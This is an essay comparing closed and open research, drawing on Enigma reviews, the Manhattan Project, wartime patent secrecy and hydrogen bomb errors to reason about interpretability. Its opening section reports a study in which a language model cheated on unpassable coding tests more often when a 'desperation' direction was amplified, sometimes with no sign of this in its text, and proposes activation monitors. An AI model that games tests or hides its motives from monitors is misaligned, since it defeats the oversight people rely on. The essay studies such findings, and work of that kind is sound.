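# Secrecy and Research Quality in Cryptography and Classified Science, and What They Suggest for Interpretability

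## Closed research and how its costs can be judged

In closed research, researchers may share their results only with people authorised by an institution or a government. Governments have run much of cryptography (the making and breaking of codes) and nuclear weapons science this way since the Second World War. They have released enough records for historians and former insiders to ask whether secrecy made the work worse. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, because a few companies build the most capable AI systems, employ researchers to study how those systems work inside, and decide which findings to publish.

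Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. A language model turns input text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a stack of layers. Each list marks a point in a space of many dimensions, and researchers look for directions in that space that correspond to something a person would recognise.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, ran the stories back through it, and averaged the activations for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all emotions, which left one direction per emotion, and removed components that also varied in emotionally neutral text. When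 the model worked on a programming task whose tests no honest solution could pass, activation along the desperation direction rose as attempts failed and fell once the model had found a trick that satisfied the tests. The researchers then used a technique called steering, in which they added the direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, at a tenth of the activations' usual size. Over seven such tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time with desperation subtracted and about 70% of the time with it added. Some of the cheating transcripts showed no sign of desperation in the text. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests monitoring such directions for early warning of misbehaviour.

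If Anthropic had kept this result internal, its own engineers could still have built the monitor. Engineers elsewhere would not have known there was anything to look for, and nobody outside could have tested whether the direction means what its discoverers think it means. For that piece of work, Anthropic's researchers would have been a closed community, which is a group of researchers who may share results only with people their institution or government has authorised. In an open field, researchers publish results that anyone may read, test and build on.

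Governments close a research community through classification, which legally restricts information to people with a security clearance. They often add compartmentalization, which limits each cleared person to the information needed for their own task. Companies cannot classify information and have to rely on contracts and trade secret law, but their secrecy resembles government secrecy fairly closely. In *Removing Knowledge*, Galison (2004) recounts how Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, looked for principles on which to base government secrecy, found none, and turned to trade secret law.

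Closure can affect research quality by changing how the original researchers or others find and fix false claims and flawed designs (error correction), and how able people move into, out of and between research communities (talent flow). A separate quantity, lead time, is the time between a discovery in a closed community and its independent discovery in the open field. Lead times vary widely. Government cryptographers knew differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, more than a decade before academics published it. By contrast, Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how groups in New York, Paris and the Soviet Union each estimated the number of neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases, within weeks of one another in March and April 1939. A group that hid its figure would have gained a lead of only weeks.

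### Result, method and object

A laboratory can withhold a result, the method behind it, or the object studied, and American nuclear secrecy has at various times covered all three. Galison reports that under the 1950 rules, a physicist could say that a neutron striking uranium-233 might release a gamma ray, but not how likely this was. The process for making uranium metal stayed secret until 1956. From 1952, engineers could publish the design and performance of a single electromagnetic unit for separating isotopes, as long as they did not identify it as a component of the production plant.

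For its work on emotion directions, Anthropic published the result and most of the method, including the word list, the prompts and the steps of the calculation. It did not release the code, the stories or the exact depth of the layer used. The model itself is also closed to outsiders, who can send text to Claude and read its answers but cannot read its activations. The paper's blackmail experiment used an early snapshot of the model that Anthropic never released.

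Outsiders could therefore check the work only on other models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated 205,200 new stories and ran the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The original study had found that the main axis of variation among its emotion directions correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the next axis at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how agitated it is). Hollowell got 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, but did not count the arousal result as replicated because it held only with the full list of emotions and in late layers. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tried two smaller open-weight models and got peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 for valence. For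 arousal they got at most 0.45, and at most 0.21 with stories from one of their two story-writing models.

The valence result looks solid, and it is not specific to Claude. The arousal result is harder to interpret. The models and stories differed, and van der Ben and colleagues had to reconstruct the procedure from its description, which they list as a possible source of numerical differences. Releasing the code and stories would have ruled out some of these explanations. Neither study tested the claim about cheating, which matters most for safety. Even if someone steered Gemma and saw no effect, Anthropic could fairly answer that the result may not apply to Claude. Secrecy about the model therefore limits how well outsiders can correct errors, even when the result and most of the method are public.

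By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the whole experiment in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), because the researchers used three open-weight models and released their code. They identified a direction that measures how far a model is acting as its usual assistant character. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and Jack Lindsey is a corresponding author of both this paper and the one on emotions.

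### How secrecy could lower quality, and how it could raise it

Much of the case against secrecy comes from people who worked within it. Quist spent his career deciding what to classify, and his list of the damage is long. Classified reports reach few reviewers, perhaps none with the right expertise, and sometimes the only people who understand a project have a stake in it. He cites the British navy, which chose a gun-control system in secret in 1912 and 1913, picked the inferior one, and paid for it at the Battle of Jutland. A small group may also share assumptions that nobody in it thinks to question. The mathematician John von Neumann told the Senate in 1946 that "in one country there is always a certain inbreeding of ideas". Then there is duplication, since people who cannot learn that a problem has been solved will solve it again. (For an adversary, of course, that is part of the purpose.)

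Compartmentalization causes the same problems within classified programs. In open laboratories, a well-connected colleague tends to pass on outside news in conversation. According to Quist, such news travels mostly in written reports in classified work, and a scientist may be unable to discuss a problem with a colleague who has the same clearance but no official need to know. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, conceded in 1946 that such restrictions might keep a scientist from doing his best work, but he thought security justified them.

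Secrecy may also make recruitment harder, because scientists want the respect of their peers and cannot earn it with work their peers cannot read. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, said that the prospect of working only on classified projects was hampering its staffing. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), an advisory body to the Pentagon, reported that highly classified laboratories were finding it harder to recruit the best people. Yet Lewis Strauss, a chairman of the Commission, argued in the 1950s that the best weapons scientists would leave if they could no longer test weapons. If he was right, some able scientists cared more about the work than about publishing it.

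Closed research can also have advantages. A government that wants something badly enough can put the relevant experts in one organisation, and their discussions may then be better than any in the open field. Quist explains the Manhattan Project this way, noting that it was secret and heavily compartmentalized but contained most of the world's leading people in the field. Secret work can also receive long and generous funding, as much American defence research did after 1945, and a team that fails out of public view can try again without losing its reputation. But secrecy protects bad ideas too. Galison's examples of unworkable programmes that it helped to protect include the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, on which the United States spent some $2.7 billion, and a stand-off missile that cost $3.9 billion.

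Almost all of this evidence is testimony. Quist writes that there "may be more errors" in classified reports than in open ones, but gives no count. The insiders are somewhat credible because they were criticising their own system, but they cannot say how large the effect is.

### An illustration with reviewers

A small calculation helps to show what the size would depend on. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a paper contains an error and that each reviewer has a probability *p* = 0.05 of finding it, independently of the others. The chance that the error survives *n* reviewers is

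(1 − *p*)ⁿ

which comes to 60% for ten reviewers and 0.6% for a hundred. On these assumptions a closed community with ten competent readers is far worse off than an open field with a hundred.

Now drop the independence. Suppose there is a probability *b* = 0.3 that all the reviewers share a blind spot, having learned the same methods or trusted the same faulty measurement, and that in this case none of them can find the error. Survival becomes

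*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

or 72% with ten reviewers and just over 30% with a hundred. It never falls below 30%, however many reviewers join. Ten more of the same kind, on top of the hundred, change almost nothing. Ten outsiders who do not share the blind spot, each with the same 5% chance, bring survival down to about 18%. Past a certain point, then, it matters more who the reviewers are than how many there are.

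The formula can also favour closed research. Ten reviewers who each have a 40% chance of finding an error are about as likely to catch it as a hundred who each have a 5% chance, and a closed community that has gathered the leading experts may come near that 40%. An open field can also have blind spots. And *n* counts only the people who actually check, usually far fewer than are free to. Hollowell looked at eight recent papers related to the emotion study and found that only one followed its extraction protocol and none reproduced the full procedure.

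### What the declassified record can show

Real values for *p*, *b* and *n* would have to come from history, and most of that history is still classified. Galison, a historian of science, estimated in 2004 that the classified world was "five to ten times larger" than the open literature that reaches libraries. His estimate drew on the 33 million classification actions that American officials took in 2001. At about ten pages each, those actions produced 330 million new classified pages, compared with the roughly 60 million pages that Harvard's libraries added in a year. He also compared the four million Americans who held clearances with the 500,000 college professors, a ratio of eight to one.

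The estimate is less certain than the phrase suggests, and Galison says nobody knows the true figure very well. From the cost of guarding documents, he calculates that there are about 7.5 billion classified pages, which is also his figure for the Library of Congress, so classified and open holdings come out about equal. An official commission in 1994 put the average classified document at three pages rather than ten, and at that length the yearly ratio to Harvard drops below two. More than 99% of the 2001 classification actions were derivative, meaning that someone had written a document drawing on information already classified. Many cleared people are not researchers, and much of what they write is not science. The numbers show that the classified record is enormous, but they are weak evidence of how much knowledge it holds.

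Outsiders see only the closed research that officials have released or someone has leaked. By the time Galison wrote, the government had released 1.1 billion of some 1.6 billion historically valuable pages at least 25 years old. Nuclear records are harder to release. In 1995 the National Research Council and the Department of Energy estimated that the department held 280 million classified pages, which its reviewers would have needed 9,000 years to read.

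Declassified records are also not a representative sample of closed research. Galison judged that the declassifications of the 1990s owed more to companies that wanted the technology than to historians or citizens. The government declassified some nuclear information in 1951 because it needed the material to prosecute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for espionage. Agencies have reason to publicise old successes and withhold embarrassments, which would make closed research look better than it was. But expensive failures tend to come out anyway, through cancelled contracts and angry legislators, while successes that are still in use stay hidden. Quist observed that if a national security secret were as well kept as the recipe for Coca-Cola, we would probably not know of it. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is stronger.

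There is also no counterfactual, because no government has run the same programme both in secret and in the open. Quist and Galison both point to fields that the United States opened after the war and then led the world in, including microwave electronics and computing. This suggests that openness helped, but officials may have opened the fields with the most commercial promise, which might have flourished anyway. The 1970 task force thought that the volume of classified technical information could usefully shrink by as much as 90%, according to the extract in the Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*, but this was also an expert judgement that did not rest on a comparison.

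Better evidence comes from two kinds of cases. In the first, closed and open researchers worked on the same problem separately, so the dates of discovery show how far ahead one group was. In the second, there is ground truth, meaning an outcome such as a weapon test or a broken cipher that settles whether a claim was right. Cryptography has more cases of both kinds than weapons science, because outsiders can attack a published cipher but cannot test a bomb.

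## Wartime secrecy, 1939 to 1945

### German reviews of the Enigma machine

After defeating Poland in 1939, the Germans found signs that Polish codebreakers had been reading messages sent with the Enigma, the cipher machine that all branches of the German armed forces relied on. The army opened an inquiry, which it called the Wicher case, and asked a new signals security unit to judge how secure the machine was. *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) reconstructs this review and several later ones, mostly from Allied interrogations of German cryptologists after the war.

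The Enigma replaced each letter the operator typed with another. Current from the key ran through a plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters, then through three wired rotors to a reflector, and back by a different path to a lamp. The rotors moved as the operator typed, so the substitution kept changing, and the receiver could read a message only by starting the rotors where the sender had started them. The sender chose a three-letter starting position and typed it twice at the start of the message, using a setting that everyone shared that day. An eavesdropper who knew this procedure could tell that the first and fourth letters of the message stood for the same letter.

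That was enough to get around the plugboard. Let *A* be the substitution at the first keystroke and *D* the substitution at the fourth. Every Enigma substitution is its own inverse, so applying *A* and then *D* turns the first enciphered letter into the fourth, and an eavesdropper could work out the whole of this product, *DA*, from a day's traffic. If *S* is the plugboard's swap, and *A*₀ and *D*₀ are the contributions of the rotors and reflector, then

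*DA* = (*SD*₀*S*)(*SA*₀*S*) = *S*(*D*₀*A*₀)*S*

because swapping twice changes nothing. Anyone who applies *DA* to a letter again and again eventually returns to that letter, having gone round a cycle. The plugboard changes which letters are in each cycle but not how long the cycles are. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski could therefore ignore it and search for the rotor setting among six rotor orders and 26³ starting positions, or 105,456 possibilities.

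German confidence in Enigma rested on much larger numbers. Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence*, reports that the manufacturer advertised more than 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter. That figure shows how long trying every possibility would take, but codebreakers look for shortcuts. Ratcliff's *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* (2003) attributes the German mistake to such statistics and to neglect of the practical mathematics of cipher machines.

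The army's reviewers did find the flaw that Rejewski had used. Carl Boehm and Friedrich Steinberg came from life insurance companies and Hans Pietsch from a journal that reviewed mathematics papers, and none of them seems to have worked in cryptology before. They spotted the flaw soon after someone asked them to look, eight years after Rejewski had noticed it. On 1 May 1940 the army stopped typing the setting twice. The air force kept doing so in one of its ciphers throughout the Norwegian campaign, which ended that June, and the navy still did so in several cases until mid-1944. Germany's six major cipher organisations, which served the high command, the army, the navy, the air force, the Foreign Office and the Nazi leadership, cooperated little.

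The Germans did not learn from the inquiry how the Poles had solved the Enigma. *Der Fall Wicher*, an article released by the American National Security Agency, reports that captured Polish officers disclosed the success but were too senior to explain it. The young cryptanalysts who could have explained it either escaped capture or were not interrogated. Compartmentalization had protected the Polish work, and because of it German cryptologists could not check the officers' claim. They had repaired the one weakness they knew about and may well have thought the danger was past.

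*Misplaced trust in signal security* (Times Higher Education, 2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, describes a further warning. In August 1943, the U-boat command logged a report from an agent inside the US Navy that the Americans were reading Enigma signals. The Germans did little about it, and their wartime code makers did not accept that the Enigma had failed until the British government announced it in 1974.

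Later reviewers varied in how much they found. The high command's cipher bureau assigned Gisbert Hasenjaeger to study the army Enigma before he had attended university, and he later admitted to missing one of its major weaknesses. Hans-Joachim Frowein, a naval lieutenant, started in July 1944 with no knowledge of the machine. Within six months he had worked out how to break the naval version using 25 letters of known or guessed text. He received a medal, but the navy made no significant changes. Otto Buggisch, an army cryptologist, listed five weaknesses for his interrogators, including two rotors that moved too rarely and a reflector that operators could not rewire. The US Army's analysts commented that fixing any one of the five could easily have kept the Allies from breaking the Enigma.

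Weierud and Zabell conclude that Germany had the talent and used it badly. Secrecy within the army was part of the problem. Walter Fricke, who designed army ciphers, told his interrogators that his group had always wanted to attack the army's own messages as if they were foreign ones, but never saw any real traffic. The group therefore did not know how operators were using the systems. When it told the communications staff in 1942 that every hand cipher was solvable, the staff replied that Germany had won all its battles so far with these ciphers and did not need to burden the troops with new ones.

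These witnesses had reason to blame their superiors for the defeat, but Buggisch's list was right even though nobody had told them that the Allies had read Enigma. If their account is fair, the Germans failed more at repairing flaws than at finding them. Publication might have helped, because a staff officer can more easily dismiss a weakness described in a secret report than one the enemy has certainly read about. It would not have removed other obstacles, such as rivalry between the services and the difficulty of replacing thousands of machines during a war.

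### Bletchley Park

Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park also worked in great secrecy, and they did much better. Their organisation had been recruiting and training academics, "men of the Professor type", for more than a year before the war. Alan Turing took its course in codebreaking in 1938 and reported for duty on 4 September 1939, the day after Britain declared war. The mathematicians Max Newman, William Tutte and Joan Clarke also worked there. Civilians worked alongside uniformed officers, and from late 1941 Winston Churchill gave the codebreakers nearly everything they asked for. They also relied on help from the Poles, who had to explain the army Enigma to them in July 1939.

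German cipher bureaus also employed strong mathematicians, three of whom later became presidents of the German Mathematical Society. But most of those with doctorates joined in 1940 or later, and the army relied largely on conscription, which brought in many actuaries and schoolteachers. Erich Hüttenhain recruited academics for the high command's bureau partly to keep important mathematicians away from the front. An air force director of cryptography wrote that the best codebreakers usually knew no combinatorics.

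Recruitment explains only part of the difference, because Bletchley also had ground truth every day. A codebreaker who thought he had found the day's Enigma setting could try it on a message and see whether it produced German. Mistakes of that kind did not last long, even though very few people could criticise the work.

German cryptologists had the same check when they attacked foreign ciphers, and they often succeeded. The army's bureau read between 10% and 20% of the traffic from an American field cipher machine, the M-209, from the autumn of 1943 until the end of the war. Wolfgang Franz, who knew nothing of cryptology when he joined the high command's bureau, broke a US State Department cipher. But when a reviewer wrongly declared the Enigma safe, nothing corrected him, because the Allies carefully hid that they were reading it. The quality of these closed bureaus' work thus depended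 on whether they had ground truth to check it against.

The Allies made similar mistakes about security. German naval codebreakers had many successes against British ciphers, and British codebreakers overestimated one of Germany's. The German Foreign Office disguised its coded messages by adding digits from printed sheets, each used only once. Nobody can break such a system if the digits are random, but these came from a machine with 240 wheels that turned according to a formula. The British regarded the system as unbreakable until an American team attacked it in 1944. The American team was also secret, but it took a fresh look at a system the British had given up on.

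### The Manhattan Project

General Groves made compartmentalization the rule throughout the Manhattan Project. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he argued that it made people more efficient as well as more discreet, because it kept them from getting involved in other people's problems.

Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. He persuaded Groves to make an exception to his rule and let scientific staff discuss their work across divisions and attend a regular colloquium on the laboratory's main problems. Groves disliked the colloquium but tolerated it. The laboratory remained closed to outsiders, but these internal discussions gave each idea far more potential critics than Groves's rule would have allowed.

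Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos during the war as a young theorist, described the best-known case of harm from compartmentalization in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for a bomb, and most of the people working there did not know what it was for. The officers in charge knew roughly how much a bomb required, and they believed the plants were safe because that much would never be in one place. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily, so a much smaller quantity dissolved in water can start a chain reaction. The reaction would not explode like a bomb, but its radiation could kill anyone nearby.

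Compartmentalization had created a hazard at the Oak Ridge plant, which Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed by chance when he saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to tell the plant's officers that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for its safety unless the people there knew how the process worked. The officers agreed, Feynman explained about neutrons, and the engineers changed their designs.

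Feynman also gave figures that come close to measuring the effect of secrecy. At Los Alamos, a group of young soldiers ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing their purpose, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what they were working on, they began improving the methods and working at night, and finished nine problems in three months. Knowing the purpose does not explain all of this ninefold increase in rate, because Feynman had just taken charge of the group and it had learned to run several problems at once. His figures may also be unreliable, since he was telling the story thirty years later and liked to entertain.

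Other scientists claimed that compartmentalization had delayed the whole project. Edward Condon, a physicist who was briefly Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in 1943 and gave the security policy as a main reason. Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, argued after the war that the restrictions had wasted a good deal of time. Both men knew the project well, but Szilard had quarrelled bitterly with Groves, and neither could know when a project with fewer restrictions would have finished. Most of the project's effort went into producing uranium-235 and plutonium, so a physicist could lose weeks to security rules without delaying a bomb that was waiting for material. Compartmentalization probably wasted some work and caused at least one serious hazard, but it is much less certain that it delayed the bomb.

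Compartmentalization also failed to keep the work from the Soviet Union. Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, and the Soviets received the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate sources. The duplication reassured them that the design was not American disinformation. The two most important spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, both worked at Los Alamos, where people talked most freely. This gives some support to Groves's view of the colloquium. But Fuchs worked on the plutonium bomb himself, so he would have learned a great deal about it even under a strict need-to-know rule.

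### Patents under secrecy orders

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied wartime secrecy orders on US patent applications, which were numerous enough to allow statistical comparison. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep an invention secret, and it would not grant the patent while the order stood. Anyone who broke an order risked losing the patent and, from 1941, up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25, and on 30 November 1945 it cancelled nearly all of those still in force. Most of the few hundred that remained concerned nuclear energy, and Gross excluded the Manhattan Project's patents from his analysis.

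Gross searched the archives of three wartime agencies and identified 8,475 secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. In the same archives he found a comparison group of 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but decided not to restrict. He linked both groups to the patents granted between 1920 and 1979 and to the citations among them. A citation here usually means that a patent examiner listed an earlier patent as closely related. Gross uses citations to measure follow-on research, meaning later work that builds on an earlier result.

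Secret patents cannot simply be compared with others, because officials picked the important ones. On average they received more than 1.5 times as many citations as other patents of the same class and year. Gross instead used the fact that the orders ended together. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year he took the gap between secret patents and other patents in the same class, and then compared the gaps:

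effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − other, filed 1945) − (secret − other, filed 1940)

This works only if officials applied similar standards throughout the war. Gross found no sign that they became more selective. The share of reviewed applications they made secret rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945. If this means they became less selective, he probably underestimated the effect.

He also estimated how a firm's likelihood of still patenting in a given field after the war depended on the share of its wartime applications in that field that officials had made secret. The main estimates are below, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The first three rows compare a firm whose applications were all secret with one that had none secret. The last row compares secret patents from 1945 with those from 1940.

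| Outcome in Gross's study | All | No wartime research contract | Wartime research contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm patents in the field, 1946–50 | −27.0 (9.0) | −39.6 (10.9) | +11.9 (17.0) |
| Firm patents in the field, 1951–55 | −30.4 (8.7) | −38.2 (10.4) | +8.8 (18.7) |
| Firm patents in the field, 1956–60 | −24.5 (8.5) | −25.5 (10.6) | +2.6 (18.0) |
| Patent receives any citation, filed 1945 against 1940 | +3.0 (2.7) | +12.9 (4.4) | −1.6 (4.0) |

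The effect on firms was large and lasted at least until 1960, but the table shows an extreme case. For a firm with a quarter of its applications in a field under secrecy, the first row implies a fall of about 7 points. Firms that held contracts with the government's wartime research office show no clear effect, perhaps because they had a customer for secret work and could get permission to share it with suppliers. Firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents had the largest fall, 67 points (standard error 15) in the late 1940s. Some of that fall may have begun before the secrecy orders, since the same firms show a fall of 27 points (standard error 18) in the late 1930s. Gross cannot be sure whether firms stopped inventing or only stopped patenting. He leans towards thinking they stopped inventing, because large firms, which are better placed to rely on trade secrets, changed less.

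Secrecy had no detectable effect on citations across all patents. Among firms without contracts, a secret patent from 1945 was about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited than one from 1940, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 22 points. The effect was strongest for receiving one or two citations and disappeared at higher numbers, so secrecy seems to have prevented the few inventions that would have built on minor patents, but not those that built on major ones. Patents kept secret only briefly were more likely to be cited by inventions filed three or four years later, but not by those filed after that. Gross writes in a summary for the policy site VoxEU that secrecy "may have wiped out a full generation of follow-on invention". That is a fair reading for firms without contracts, but his data do not show it for American invention as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy orders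 grew quickly both before and after the war.

Two checks support the idea that secrecy caused the difference. The pattern does not appear in patents that officials reviewed but did not make secret, or in firms' citations of their own patents, which secrecy should not have affected. Because the Patent Office printed citations only from 1947, Gross also traced 561 new technical words from patent titles. Words from secret patents spread less the longer the secrecy had lasted.

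The evidence on commercialization is thinner. Gross searched five editions of the product catalogue of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for 572 new chemical terms. A typical edition contained about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. This is consistent with the orders keeping products off the market until the orders ended. But the catalogues cover only one company, and fewer than about 100 of the new words in all of Gross's data came from secret patents, so the shortfall in each catalogue was at most about ten words.

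Secrecy seems to have kept the technology out of public view. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than other new words in the text of other patents or in the books that Google has scanned. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed high. Wartime censorship and military classification ended at about the same time, so the patent orders may explain only part of the change. The test also measures only public use, so it would not detect a spy copying a radar design.

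The patent data cannot show whether secrecy led to more scientific errors. An examiner grants a patent for something new and useful without repeating the inventor's experiments or checking his explanation of why the device works, and patents have no equivalent of a failed replication. If a line of invention ended under secrecy, the citation counts look the same whether the idea was bad or was promising but nobody heard about it. Gross's study is strong evidence that secrecy can reduce follow-on research and push firms out of a field. The Enigma reviews and the Oak Ridge hazard are more informative about error correction, although each is a single case.

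### Pre-war science and the length of the war

The successful wartime programmes started with knowledge and people from open research. Physicists published the discovery of nuclear fission and the first estimates of neutron release in 1939, and Rejewski's attack on the Enigma used ordinary results about permutations. Turing, Newman and most of the senior physicists at Los Alamos had trained in universities, where others could read and criticise their work, and governments could see from their publications whom to recruit.

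Most of them also expected to go back. Fricke told his interrogators that he hoped to return to the Hamburg observatory and do useful work again, and he did return to astronomy. People will more easily give up publishing for a few years, in a war they want to win, than for a whole career. A community that stays closed for decades has to keep recruiting people who will give it up for a career, and has to train many of them itself. It also has more time to build on its own mistakes, as Los Alamos did with wartime hydrogen bomb calculations that nobody overturned until 1950.

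The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz later argued that secrecy works only briefly. The Manhattan Project and Bletchley Park are consistent with this, but neither lasted long enough to test it. Gross similarly cautions that the secrecy he studied might have had very different effects if it had lasted longer. The United States later kept some inventions secret for longer. In 1951 Congress extended the Patent Office's wartime secrecy power into peacetime. Secrecy orders last a year, and agencies can renew them.

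## Classified weapons laboratories, 1946 to the present

After the war, the United States made nuclear secrecy permanent. Galison explains that under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, information about nuclear weapons becomes secret as soon as anyone writes it down, even if that person has no clearance and thought of it alone. Physicists outside the laboratories could therefore do little to correct the work inside them, and the laboratories had to find their critics among people with clearances.

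### A rival laboratory, cleared advisers and full-scale tests

Los Alamos had no American competitor until 1952, when the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Edward Teller, a physicist who had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since the war, lobbied for it against the wishes of the Atomic Energy Commission. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, both fizzled, and the first left more than half of its steel tower standing. The laboratory recovered, and teams from Livermore and Los Alamos competed to design warheads throughout the Cold War. A committee that later studied the system, in the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), credits these competitions with real innovations. (The NNSA, or National Nuclear Security Administration, is the agency that now runs the laboratories.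 A third one, Sandia, engineers the non-nuclear parts.)

Weapons scientists also met at classified conferences on weapons physics, and from the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency sponsored a classified periodical, the *Journal of Defense Research*. The government brought in cleared outside reviewers, experts who get access to an institution's secret work to judge it. Many belonged to JASON, a group of mostly university scientists that was founded in 1960 and studies defence problems over the summer.

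Until 1992 the laboratories could also test their designs by detonating them. Campbell, Diven and other Los Alamos staff insist in *Field Testing* that only a detonation could verify the theory behind a device. According to Grant's *Bridging Divider* (2021), the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the last on 23 September 1992. The National Academies committee found that reviews had been less frequent and less formal in those years, mainly because the laboratories could run a test. A test was a crude check. It showed whether a device worked, but working out why one had failed still took a good deal of physics.

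### Two errors in hydrogen bomb research

Teller's wartime design for a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, needed a fission bomb to ignite one part of a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion was then supposed to spread through the rest by itself, which it could do only if it heated the fuel faster than the fuel lost energy. In April 1946 a secret conference at Los Alamos reviewed the wartime calculations and concluded that the design would probably work. Robert Serber, a physicist who attended, later recalled that he had objected to the draft report's optimism and that Teller had agreed to changes that never appeared.

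President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. At about that time Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, and his colleague Cornelius Everett began working through the ignition problem with slide rules and desk calculators. Within months they found that the Super would need far more tritium, a form of hydrogen, than Teller had assumed. Tritium was scarce, and making it used reactor capacity that could otherwise produce plutonium. Ulam then studied the next stage with Enrico Fermi and found that the reaction would probably die out even if it started. Calculations on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, supported Ulam and Everett's finding about ignition. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller proposed a different design, and a test in November 1952 showed that its principle worked.

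The closed community corrected its own error without a test, but the correction took four years and came after the President's decision. Secrecy was probably not the main reason for the delay. Most of the senior physicists had left Los Alamos in 1945, those who stayed gave priority to fission bombs, and the computers they needed did not yet exist. Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theorists during the war, later wrote that nobody could blame Teller for getting the calculations wrong in 1946, but he did blame Teller for leading the country into a large programme based on calculations that Teller must have known were incomplete.

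Secrecy limited who could check those calculations. In an open field, a professor could have given the problem to a graduate student. Clearing a few eminent outsiders did not make up for this. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, opposed the crash programme mainly on moral and strategic grounds, but judged that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The advisers were very able, but they relied on much the same calculations as everyone else.

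The second error went undetected until Los Alamos conducted the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The designers expected the device to yield about 6 megatons (the energy of 6 million tons of TNT), but it yielded about 15. Its fuel contained lithium-6, which they had counted on to produce tritium, and lithium-7, which they had treated as inert. Very fast neutrons also split lithium-7, producing tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause further reactions. Harold Agnew, who later directed Los Alamos, explained that the group measuring lithium's behaviour had used a technique that missed this reaction.

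The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose 23 crew members all fell ill. One of them died that September. Both the yield and the wind contributed to the exposure. American officials would not disclose what the fallout contained, so Japanese chemists had to analyse ash from the boat themselves.

A university group with a suitable neutron source could have measured the behaviour of lithium-7, which is ordinary nuclear physics. But nobody outside the classified laboratories knew that a prediction depended on it, so nobody had a reason to hurry. Having a rival laboratory, Livermore, did not prevent the error either. Livermore was having trouble with its own designs, and its device in the same series gave about a tenth of the expected yield. The error became undeniable once the bomb it affected was tested.

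### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s scientists disputed the result of a nuclear test because they disagreed about the instrument that measured it. Livermore was trying to use the energy of a nuclear explosion to drive a beam of X-rays that might eventually destroy missiles in flight. The project became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983 and the press called "Star Wars". A weapon would need an extremely bright beam, so Livermore had to measure the beam's power accurately, underground, in the instant before the explosion destroyed the equipment.

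In November 1985, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Shadow Over 'Star Wars'*, which followed the paper's own reporting, described warnings by Los Alamos scientists that a key measuring device had a serious design flaw. Internal reviewers at Livermore had agreed with them about the test results. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon to postpone the next test, but the Pentagon refused.

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, then investigated. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) found no "design flaw" as such, but said it could not explain why in an unclassified document. It confirmed that the power calculations from past tests were inaccurate. The Department of Energy explained that the intense pulse interacted strongly with the device measuring it. GAO also found that Livermore's analysts had raised questions about the data, and that the critics named in the press were participants in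 the programme or its peer reviewers. Livermore had briefed the missile defence office on its results in June 1985 and returned in July with revised figures.

On this evidence, review inside the closed community worked fairly well. Los Alamos had the expertise to question the measurement and no stake in defending it, and Livermore's own staff did not suppress the problem. But citizens without a clearance could not judge whether the device had been badly designed or had merely given uncertain readings, because the evidence they needed to tell was secret.

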